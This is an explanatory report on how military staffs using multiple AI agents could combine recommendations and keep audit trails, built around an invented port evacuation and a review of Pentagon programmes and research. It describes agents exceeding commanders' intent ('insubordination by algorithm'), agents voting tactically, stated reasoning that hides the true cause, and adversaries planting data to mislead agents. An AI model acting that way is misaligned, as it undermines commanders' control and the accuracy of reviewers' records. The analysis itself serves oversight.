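# Decision protocols and audit trails for military staffs that use AI agents

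## What are an agentic staff, a decision protocol and an audit trail?

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists who help a commander run a force. They gather information, work out what the force could do about a problem, write the orders once the commander has chosen, and then watch whether the orders are working. The commander is responsible for the decision, but in a large headquarters hundreds of people can be involved in preparing it.

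Armed forces, most visibly those of the United States, have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents. An *agent* here is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps, using tools and data, without a new instruction for each step. An *agentic staff* is a headquarters staff in which agents do part of the analysis and planning under human officers. Its *decision protocol* is the set of rules for who contributes and in what order, how differing views are combined into one recommendation, and who may approve it. Its *audit trail* is a protected, time-ordered record from which an authorised reviewer can reconstruct how the staff reached a decision and who made it.

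### Staff sections and planning steps

Most Western armies divide a staff into numbered sections. Section 1 handles personnel, section 2 intelligence, section 3 operations and section 4 logistics. In the American system, a letter before the number shows the kind of headquarters: S for a battalion or brigade, G for a larger formation under a general, and J for a joint command that combines the services. "J-2" therefore means the intelligence section of a joint headquarters or, informally, the officer who runs it. Bigger headquarters add more sections, such as 5 for plans and 6 for communications. Legal advisers usually sit outside the numbered sections and can speak directly to the commander.

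Each staff section knows only part of the problem, so the staff needs a common procedure for combining what the sections know. The US Army uses the military decision-making process, which has seven steps, and joint and NATO headquarters use similar procedures. In an invented example, a headquarters has orders to move civilians out of a port. It can send them along the coast road (route A), send them inland over a bridge (route B), or keep them where they are for twelve hours until aircraft arrive (option C).

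| Step | What the staff does | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Takes in the order and sets a timetable | Works out how many hours it has |
| Mission analysis | Defines the problem, tasks, limits, assumptions and risks | Counts the civilians, lists the roads, assumes the bridge will carry buses |
| Development of courses of action | Builds complete options | Drafts A, B and C |
| Analysis of courses of action | Plays each option through against what could go wrong ("wargaming") | A bus breaks down on the coast road; the aircraft come late |
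| Comparison | Judges all options by the same criteria | Weighs time, danger and comfort for the sick |
| Approval | Puts the options to the commander, who picks one, changes it or sends the staff back | The commander chooses a way out |
| Orders production | Writes and issues the order | Drivers, escorts and medics get their timings |

A *course of action* is one complete option for carrying out the mission. Mission analysis is risky because it comes before the staff has drafted any courses of action. If the staff assumes during mission analysis that the bridge will carry buses, that assumption goes into the draft of route B, the wargame and the comparison. By the time the commander sees a finished slide, nobody may remember that it was an assumption.

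The procedure is also slow, and much of the time goes on gathering information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, quotes the estimate. Cukor was talking about intelligence and targeting and has good reason to praise the project, but the complaint is also common in planning cells, and it explains much of the demand for agents.

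### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise reports and draft orders. On its own, it responds to one prompt and stops. Harvard's Belfer Center distinguishes popular language models, which need a separate prompt for each simple task, from agentic systems, which can keep working on a large problem while conditions change.

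Most of the difference lies in the software around the model, which gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a map service, a vehicle database and a weather feed. The model names a tool and an input, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model names the next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, reaches a limit on time or cost, or is halted by a rule for a person to check.

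A *multi-agent system* is several of these loops that pass work to one another, usually with software (an "orchestrator") that assigns the work. The agents can differ in their instructions, the data they are allowed to access and the underlying model. They can also be much more alike than their names suggest, since an "intelligence agent" and a "logistics agent" may be the same model with different prompts.

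None of these terms has a settled definition. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compared how leading technology firms and consultancies define agentic AI and found seven features, including memory, planning, learning from feedback and working with other systems. Autonomy was the only feature common to all the definitions, and the firms disagreed on what counts as autonomous: IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to treat a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. A military buyer whose contract asks for "agentic capabilities" could therefore get a chatbot or a system that starts work nobody asked it to start. The brief proposes that defence agencies stop arguing over whether a system is an agent and instead ask questions close to those a decision protocol has to answer: where the system sits in the workflow, what it may begin without human approval, and who is responsible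 when it acts.

### What is in use

The system whose name comes closest to these ideas is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The named contractors are Palantir, a large data-integration company, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents.

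The department sets one firm limit. Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This keeps commanders in control of the approval step in planning but gives them less control over the earlier steps. Those steps matter because agents that reduce a day of reporting to a handful of options in seconds also decide which options the commander will never see. The department promised testing, operational evaluation and oversight, but its announcement includes no rule for what happens when agents disagree and no description of the record they leave.

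Agent Network builds on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is older and much bigger. Maven shows many data feeds on one shared map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The platform now includes Maven Agent Studio, which gives users assistants equipped with their organisation's own information and tools. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley, the head of CDAO, has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, and Marines already file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

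Maven is best known for targeting. In Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, the CDAO chief told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. The same software also does more routine work, which looks much more like the port. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, seated data scientists on its operations floor during that war and had them build tools on the spot, about 33 in the first two weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes one that read incoming State Department cables and summarised those touching on bases and overflight rights. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a summary of the past day's movements, including late ones, a task that used to take four or five people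 hours. The command also used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the operation, and about half of the early tools are still in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. These figures all come from one official, Ryan Samuelson, who runs the command's data and AI work. They measure speed, not how often the 15-second summary was wrong or whether anyone would have noticed.

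GenAI.mil is the general-purpose platform, open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors since December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models at the end of August 2026, all cleared for sensitive but unclassified work (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). A dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons kept Anthropic's Claude off it. By September, more than two million people were using the platform in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Users can also build their own agents. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, told a conference in November that an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported.

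Thunderforge is the American project aimed most directly at planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, gave Scale AI the prototype contract, with software from Anduril and Microsoft, for the commands covering the Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025). The design would put agents inside the wargaming step, where several would criticise a plan in parallel, each from the standpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners missed. Planners in the Pacific tried parts of it in a tabletop exercise that June, according to the IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. It is hard to judge from outside how far the project has come since. In January 2026 two Scale AI employees, Tadross and Jonker (2026), still wrote in the future tense about agents that would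 run thousands of simulations overnight, in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*. By the autumn the company was advertising a 36 percent cut in planning time, in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but this figure should be treated with caution because it comes from the seller.

Other work is less advanced. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the US Army's experiments with COA-GPT, software that helps soldiers draft courses of action. In his May testimony, Stanley mentioned an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command as a next step after the shared data environments already built with the command. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, but the programmes continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's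 *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

It is unclear how many agents the department has. In April a research official said that staff had built 100,000 on GenAI.mil in about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). In May Stanley told Congress that the platform had deployed over 60,000, and in June his office wrote of "hundreds of thousands" (CDAO, 2026). Perhaps "built" and "deployed" mean different things, and many agents were surely quick experiments. Still, a department that gives three such figures in three months probably has no single register of what its agents are doing. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking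 how every agent performs is a major challenge. The reporter paraphrased the official as saying that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

In the same article, Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs and edits a newspaper about agents, worries less about stupid agents than about self-assured ones that nobody restrains, records or answers for. Pashkov asks for a leash, a logbook and a responsible human. A decision protocol is meant to restrain the agents and make a human responsible for them, and an audit trail is meant to record what they do.

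### Five advisers and one bridge

In the port example, the headquarters has five agents. The intelligence agent reports on threats and road conditions. The operations agent works out how a convoy would move and how long it would take. The logistics agent counts buses, fuel and drivers, and the legal agent checks each option against the headquarters' duties toward the civilians. The fifth agent, the challenger, has instructions to find faults in whatever the others propose. Officers could divide the work differently, but these five are enough to show why rules are necessary.

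If the agents disagree about the route, the protocol needs an *aggregation rule* to turn their five answers into one recommendation. The rule might be a simple majority vote, a consensus threshold (say four out of five, with the agents reading one another's answers and trying again until they reach it), or the judgment of a sixth model. The same five answers can produce route A under one rule and route B under another, so the choice of rule is part of the decision. The order in which the agents work also matters, because the operations agent's agreement with the intelligence agent is weaker evidence if it read that agent's report before writing its own.

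The next step is a *decision gate*, a point where the process stops until a named human approves, changes or rejects what the agents propose. At the port there would be at least one gate, before the order goes out. A careful headquarters might add another after mission analysis, while the assumptions are still easy to see. A gate works only if the person responsible actually judges the proposal. People tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or contrary evidence, which psychologists call *automation bias*, and a tired officer at four in the morning is unlikely to be an exception.

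The staff at the port does not know that its intelligence agent and operations agent both rely on the same outdated image of the bridge. When the intelligence agent reports that the bridge is open and the operations agent builds a convoy timetable across it, an officer sees two specialists agreeing, although there is only one piece of evidence. This is a *correlated error*, a mistake that several agents make together because they share a model, a source or a prompt. Adding more agents does not help if they all use the same image.

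Such a failure can happen by accident, but someone could also cause it deliberately. Gen. Randall Reed, who commands US Transportation Command, warned in September that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", as Lawrence reported in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). A planted photograph would reach the port's agents by the same path as an old one left in a database.

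### Logs, provenance and explanations

Suppose the commander approves route B, the convoy stops short of the bridge, and an investigator later wants to know why the headquarters sent it that way. Laws and military regulations require records for such cases to varying degrees, but "a record" can mean several things, which people often confuse.

A *raw log* is the record that software writes as it runs. It includes every prompt, query and reply, along with events such as "06:12, intelligence agent opened image file 4471". One morning's planning produces thousands of entries. In the port example, two of them show that different agents opened the same image, but perhaps several hundred lines separate them. An investigator who already suspects the image will find these entries quickly, but one who doesn't could spend days reading the log.

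*Provenance* is the set of recorded links from an output back to the data, models, agents and people that produced it. Here the investigator starts at the recommendation and works backwards. The recommendation of route B relied on a timetable from the operations agent and a road report from the intelligence agent, and both relied on file 4471. The investigator can now see that they shared a source, and how old it was if somebody recorded the file's date. Provenance is the most useful record for this failure, and the staff could have used it before the commander chose.

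An *explanation* is different in kind. When asked why it favoured route B, the operations agent will write a fluent answer, for instance that the inland road is shorter and keeps the buses away from the exposed coast. All of this may be true, and the answer may not mention the image. This is the agent's *stated reasoning*, the account a model writes for its answer, and it may differ from what caused the answer. A human officer's account of a decision can be unreliable too, but an officer can answer an inquiry's questions about what he saw and when, and can be held to those answers.

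An audit trail needs the log for completeness and the provenance links to make the log usable. It should also keep the explanations, because those are what the humans at the gate read. It needs to record who approved, when, and what was on their screen. It also needs protection from tampering, because a reviewer can't put much trust in a record that anyone can quietly edit after a bad outcome.

Even a complete trail does not show whether a particular input changed the decision. The links show that the operations agent received the image, but the agent might have chosen route B without it. One way to find out is *replay*, which means running the recorded decision again, unchanged or with one input altered, to see what the output depended on. At the port, that would mean giving the agents the same morning's inputs again with file 4471 removed.

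## How could staff work be divided among agents and officers?

Apart from the challenger, the agents at the port are organized like the staff they work for. Officers would find that layout easy to understand, but others are possible, and the choice affects who could notice, before the commander decides, that the image of the bridge is outdated.

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 paper for CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the numbered staff, a system some 200 years old that they trace to Napoleon, has become too slow. They expect agents to cut planning from days to minutes, and they sketch three smaller alternatives that could work at that pace, each drawing on a different sociologist.

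### Three designs for an agentic staff

Suppose the commander asks all three staffs the same question: can the buses leave by the inland bridge?

The *Networked Staff* keeps the staff sections but shrinks them and gives each its own agent. A small intelligence team and its agent assess the state of the bridge. The agent passes the result straight to the operations agent, which uses it to build a timetable, and to the logistics agent, which uses it to calculate the fuel needed. Each agent weighs the data it receives from the others, and officers review the products before they reach the commander. The intelligence officer can see that the assessment rests on one photograph, but the logistics officer sees only a fuel figure, and nobody below the commander is in charge of the whole answer.

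Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that this staff is brittle if the links between agents break, that human review could slow it down, and that sections with no arbiter can work to conflicting priorities. The port example shows a failure that is harder to notice because every link works. The intelligence agent reports "open, according to one image of unknown date", but only "open" appears in the timetable.

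The *Relational Staff* turns the sections into agents and groups them into teams, which the report calls "netdoms". Each team has its own intelligence, operations and logistics agents and can run a whole planning cycle in seconds. A human "switcher", probably the commander, gives the teams different instructions and compares the complete plans they return. At the port, one team might be told to empty the place as fast as possible and another to spare the sick a long ride. The switcher then sees route B next to option C and decides between them alone.

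This design needs the fewest people and requires the most from them. Jensen and Strohmeyer think a commander without enough experience and judgement will struggle to ask the teams the right questions, and trained switchers will be so few that an enemy would target them. Competition between the teams also does not prevent correlated errors. If both teams use file 4471, the switcher can compare their plans without learning that the bridge is in doubt, because no officer traced the road report into either plan.

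The *Adaptive Staff* is organized around the planning process instead of the staff functions. A small human staff works with a planning agent that draws on doctrine, history and lessons from past operations. Operations agents check its draft against readiness and supplies and send back corrections. People and agents each adjust the plan through their own feedback loop. At the port, the planning agent proposes the bridge, and the draft changes when an operations agent finds that two buses have broken down. The draft changes again when a driver reports soft ground on the approach road. Officers working as "facilitators" reconcile conflicting recommendations, and the commander still decides.

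Of the three designs, this one gives the staff the best chance of catching the bad image, provided somebody on the road reports in time. But the same loops can leave agents waiting hours for updates, and they admit false reports as easily as true ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer also concede that commanders may struggle to trace how a recommendation arose. In the staff they describe, no decision is ever final, yet bus drivers need a final decision and a later reviewer needs to know which version the commander approved.

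### How the Adaptive Staff came first

The researchers preferred the Adaptive Staff. To reach that conclusion, they loaded more than 200 texts into Donovan, a Scale AI platform, so that language models could use them when answering. The texts covered the three sociologists, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. The researchers then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model had to demonstrate knowledge of the sociologist's ideas, describe a staff based on them, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a "firepower strike" on command posts and supply hubs, and a landing. About ten experienced officers discussed the output at each of three workshops in winter 2024. The models produced the numerical scores, 90 for each design.

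| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall average, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer report in their key findings that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all models and scenarios, but in their appendix the Relational Staff ranks first in the landing. The Adaptive Staff's published overall average of 4.39 also appears to be wrong, since its three campaign scores average 4.23. The same calculation reproduces the published averages of the other two designs exactly. With an average of 4.23, the Adaptive Staff still leads, by 0.33 instead of 0.49.

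The arithmetic matters less than the fact that no headquarters ran any of these staffs. The models rated written descriptions that they had helped to produce. The report found significant differences between the designs using an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than the scatter in the scores would explain. But the 90 scores came from asking three models the same questions repeatedly, not from trials of a staff, so they show how consistent each model's ratings are, and consistent ratings can still be wrong. The scoring also left out the existing staff, so it cannot support the report's claim that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than the existing one.

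Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, funded their work. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which supplied the platform for the study and holds the Thunderforge contract. Strohmeyer also previously ran CDAO's series of command experiments, and the report's first recommendation is a follow-on to those experiments.

The designs may still be good, but their ranking is best read as a hypothesis that should be tested with real officers. The paper calls its results "only illustrative" and asks for years of trials with outside evaluation. It also describes a case where its top-ranked design might do worse. Early in a blockade, when the rules are ambiguous and the stakes are political, a human switcher might stop an escalation that a faster staff would miss.

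### Orchestrators, pipelines and peers

A staff diagram leaves open how the software passes work around. Engineers mostly choose among a few forms.

In the first, the *orchestrator* is an agent that splits up the request and assembles the specialists' results. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes this arrangement. To plan a route, an agent would query maps, weather forecasts and reports on dangerous areas, then offer alternatives with the risks of each. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. The orchestrator makes it clear where the answer was assembled, but it also controls what the specialists work on, so none of them will check the age of the bridge image unless it assigns that task.

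In a *pipeline*, agents work in a fixed order, and each starts from the previous one's output. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, propose something close to this for military planning in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They match AI techniques to each stage from mission analysis to the choice of a course of action. A pipeline suits a staff because it follows steps that officers already know, and the work can be inspected at every handover. But as in existing staff work, early mistakes carry forward. Park and colleagues warn that careless analysis of the terrain and the enemy can ruin the manoeuvre plan. Like the Brazilian proposal, the paper describes a design but does not test it.

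*Peers* exchange messages directly, with no agent in charge. The Networked Staff comes closest to this. In a simpler variant, the agents never read each other's output, and a final step combines their answers. The Relational Staff uses this variant between its teams, with a human combining the answers. The Adaptive Staff is roughly a pipeline whose last stage feeds back into its first.

### Four agents in a simulator

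In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Zhengzhou University in China tested dividing the planning of a simulated air raid among four agents. Pathfinder proposes routes, and Analyst estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time for each. Planner turns this into timed actions for every aircraft. Validator checks the plan using fixed rules, not a language model, and sends any violation back to Planner for repair. The port could use a similar check, since comparing a loaded bus's weight with the bridge's rated load requires no judgement.

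The baseline was a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. It succeeded in 72 percent of runs and the team in 86 percent, while average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. The researchers then removed the agents one at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Average aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one step | 72% | 2.28 |
| Team without Pathfinder | 65% | 2.41 |
| Team without Planner | 73% | 1.97 |
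| Team without Analyst | 77% | 1.43 |
| Full team | 86% | 1.33 |

Without Pathfinder, the remaining team did worse than the single model. So the number of agents did not produce the benefit, and a team with badly chosen roles can do worse than a single model. In a separate comparison against a more capable simulated opponent, the full team succeeded in 61 percent of runs, compared with 49 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of four single models.

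The setting is very different from a headquarters. The simulator is two-dimensional, a run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and no human takes part. The single model also got only one attempt, while the team made several model calls and could repair its mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore cannot separate the value of dividing the work from the value of doing more of it.

The same paper reports a smaller exercise that bears on the CSIS scores. A language model reading the text, human experts, and a simulator each ranked seven plans. The experts' order matched the simulator's except that the top two were swapped. The language model misplaced four plans, including one it ranked fourth that read well but suffered severe losses in the simulator. Seven plans are few and the simulator is not reality, but the exercise shows that a model's ranking of written plans can differ from how they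 perform when run.

### When several agents beat one

Many studies share the flaw in IFPV's baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and its most common answer was used. Against baselines that allowed repeated answers or matched the team's resources, the teams trailed by about four percentage points on average. These results can't be generalised to the whole field because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and most of the 53 lost advantages were small enough to have been noise. Still, a headquarters that is offered a team of five agents should first test how well one agent performs with five attempts.

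Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams of agents while holding the amount of reasoning text equal. On questions that require chaining several facts, one agent matched or beat the teams. Their explanation is that information can be lost at every handover between agents, and a single agent that has all the material needs no handovers. For example, a message about an image of a bridge can leave out the image's date, but it cannot add anything that the image did not contain.

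Teams of agents can still far outperform a single agent on tasks that suit them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9 percent of the time and a team under an orchestrator 63.1 percent. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, the single agent reached 56.8 percent, the best team 34.6 percent and the worst 17.0 percent. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the teams did no better than the single agent.

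The difference depended on whether the work could be divided into independent parts. In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and the messages between them used up the budget. Planning an evacuation involves both kinds of work. Counting buses and listing the legal duties can happen at the same time, but in a convoy timetable one late departure shifts everything after it.

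Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of a task. The statistical support for this weakened when they accounted for having only six benchmarks, and none of their models is newer than 2025. If the pattern holds, better models will make large agent staffs less useful, because single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks.

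The same study reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work the coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of one agent. The independent agents succeeded on 37.0 percent of tasks, the single agent on 46.6 percent and the orchestrated team on 46.3 percent. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the software strung their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

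An orchestrator seems to contain errors that unsupervised agents pass on, but the single agent completed about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as the orchestrated team. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting tasks, affected 1.8 percent of cases when the specialists worked only through the orchestrator and 12.4 percent when they could also talk to each other.

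### When each agent holds part of the evidence

The experiments suggest that agents are poor at combining knowledge that is split among them. This is a reason not to divide it as staff sections do, with intelligence files going to one agent and fuel records to another.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave four agents seven shared facts and one private fact each, then had them discuss a decision. The private facts, such as a river just below the bridge or a fire blocking the supply truck, could have come from the port. Agents running on GPT-4.1 did well when each had all the facts. When the facts were split, the discussion settled on what everyone already knew and left out the private facts. HiddenBench, the benchmark built from this work, covers 15 models. According to *Consilience* (2026),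 neither size nor general reasoning strength reliably predicts which models pool their information well.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found an even larger gap with a small open model. Five copies, each holding part of the evidence, reached the right answer through debate 18 percent of the time. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time, and guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. All the agents mentioned everything in their private shares in only 6 percent of cases. In a follow-up with another model, 94 percent of the text was private reasoning that the other agents never received, and the team was never right in 50 attempts. Debate can also lead agents to agree on a wrong answer. On ordinary exam questions, where all agents had the same material, this happened in 16.4 percent of debates, while five answers drawn separately were unanimous and wrong 2.4 percent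 of the time.

This counts against the Networked Staff, which depends on specialists telling each other what matters, but it does not rule out teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can help: the agents hold different evidence and share it, something outside the conversation can check the answers, or the agents run on different models that make different mistakes. IFPV's rule-based Validator fits the second condition. The evidence for mixing models is weaker. Pairing two small models made their errors less alike but barely improved their vote, and when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under an orchestrator, results averaged 12.6 percentage points lower than with strong models alone.

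For the port, this suggests not copying the staff chart. Separate agents could gather the estimates that do not depend on one another. A single agent would then build the timetable from the source material, including the image and its date, rather than from another agent's summary. A fixed rule would check the bridge load. Where security rules prevent any one agent from reading everything, each agent could be required to list the facts that only it has before it makes a recommendation. No headquarters has published a trial of such an arrangement, and it does not settle how to combine several recommendations into one.

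### How much the officers should keep

The experiments with teams of agents included no officers, so they cannot show how much of the work people should keep. Arguments about that division still rest mostly on principle.

Annett and Giordano (2025) wrote *The Agentic Database and Military Command* for the National Defense University, in a personal capacity, in response to a commercial vision of databases that reason and act. They call the idea of agents as "primary drivers" fundamentally inappropriate for military command and want humans to keep that role. One reason is that an agent can do something nobody programmed or expected and exceed what the commander intended, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". This is a real problem even if the software has no motive to disobey. For example, an operations agent told to clear the port quickly and given access to a booking system might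 requisition the coaches that the local hospital was counting on.

Their other main argument is that part of a commander's value lies in being able to slow a decision down, and that systems built for speed can fall into cycles of action and reaction that people no longer follow, especially if the other side has such systems too. This conflicts with the CSIS report, which treats tempo as a substitute for size. At the port, option C is to wait twelve hours, and a staff that measures itself by how fast it acts may never fairly consider it.

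*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues nearly the opposite. Nichols wants the Pentagon to organise agents as subordinates rather than treat them only as tools that assist people. Commanders would state their intent and own every risk, and the agents would keep working when the commander is out of reach. Nichols's supporting experience comes from a hobby in which dozens of agents in a Maryland basement look for underpriced computer hardware, and a mistake costs only a little money. The essay is more persuasive about how to qualify agents. In published test results, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols concludes that commanders should certify agents task by task, as they do people. Annett and Giordano could cite the same results as evidence that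 nobody can predict where an agent will fail.

Both sides hold a human responsible for the outcome, but they disagree about what agents may do without a new human decision. If the agents learn that the bridge is closed while the convoy is on its way, Nichols's approach would let them send the buses to the coast road themselves, because the commander's intent was to get the civilians out. Annett and Giordano would want an officer to make that choice, even if the buses have to wait at the roadside until one answers the radio.

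## How should several agents arrive at one recommendation?

Suppose the five agents at the port have each ranked the three options. The intelligence and operations agents put the inland bridge first, the coast road second and waiting for the aircraft last (B, A, C). The logistics and legal agents put waiting first because it is easiest on the sick, then the coast road, then the bridge (C, A, B). The challenger puts the coast road first, then waiting, then the bridge (A, C, B). No option is the first choice of more than two agents, so the staff's recommendation depends on the aggregation rule.

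### The same rankings under different rules

Most aggregation rules are either voting rules, which keep several proposals open until the agents vote, or consensus rules, which have the agents revise a shared answer until enough of them accept it. A headquarters can also give the choice to a *judge*, another agent that reads the others' answers and then picks one or writes its own. It can also give one role a *veto*, the power to remove an option regardless of what the others think.

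| Rule | How it works | Result at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | One vote each; most votes wins | B and C tie with two votes each |
| Simple voting with a run-off | The top two options go to a second vote | C beats B, 3–2 |
| Ranked voting | Two points for a first place, one for a second, none for a third | A wins with 6 points; C has 5, B has 4 |
| Approval voting | Each agent approves as many options as it likes | A wins if each agent approves its top two; all tie if each approves everything |
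| Cumulative voting | Each agent divides a fixed number of points, such as 25 | Depends on how the agents spread their points |
| Majority consensus | Discussion until more than half agree (3 of 5) | No agreement yet |
| Supermajority consensus | Discussion until more than 66 percent agree (4 of 5) | No agreement yet |
| Unanimity consensus | Discussion until all agree | No agreement; if that persists, the commander chooses without a recommendation |
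| Judge | One agent decides after reading the rest | Whatever the judge prefers |
| Veto for the legal agent | The legal agent can strike out an option before the count | A wins on a vote if the agent strikes out B or C |

Route A wins on points, but simple voting eliminates it immediately because only the challenger ranked it first. Nobody ranked it last, and it would beat both B and C by three to two in head-to-head votes.

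Cumulative voting can even select route B without any change in the agents' rankings. If the intelligence and operations agents each put all 25 of their points on B, the logistics and legal agents each give 15 to C and 10 to A, and the challenger gives 15 to A and 10 to C, then B wins with 50 points against 40 for C and 35 for A. The rule favors agents that express the least doubt, which at the port are the intelligence and operations agents, and both rely on the same outdated image.

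The result of ranked voting is fragile too. If the logistics agent alone swaps its second and third choices, all three options tie on five points. This could happen by accident. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) notes, citing earlier work, that language models' votes can depend on the order in which a prompt lists the options. Agents could also change their votes tactically. The intelligence and operations agents would lose a run-off to C, their last choice, but if they voted for A at the start, A would get three votes and win outright.

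A veto is better suited to deciding whether an option is allowed than which option is best. If taking the sick over the bridge would breach the headquarters' duties toward them, four votes for B would not make it lawful. But a mistaken veto also removes an option, and the mistake is harder to notice because the option disappears before the votes are counted. It would be safer to let the legal agent suspend an option and name the duty at stake, then have a human legal adviser confirm or lift the suspension.

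The headquarters should fix the rule, including what happens after a tie, before anyone sees the rankings, because anyone who picks the rule afterward is in effect picking the route. Designers of multi-agent systems mostly choose simple rules. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 46 percent of the designs it covers use a majority vote, 21 percent have the agents discuss until they all agree, 13 percent have a judge weigh the arguments, and 5 percent use weighted votes.

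### Tests of voting and consensus

Earlier studies usually changed several things at once, which made it hard to tell what the decision rule contributed. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) changed only the rule. It compared the four voting rules and three consensus rules in the table above, using three agents that ran on the same Llama 3 model with different expert personas. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. Under the consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped once enough of them agreed.

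With the small version of the model (8 billion parameters), voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tests but lost to it by 2.8 points on three knowledge tests. These voting averages exclude approval voting. The results for the large version (70 billion) were quite different.

| Test | Small model: voting | Small model: consensus | Large model: voting | Large model: consensus | Large model alone, reasoning step by step |
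|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
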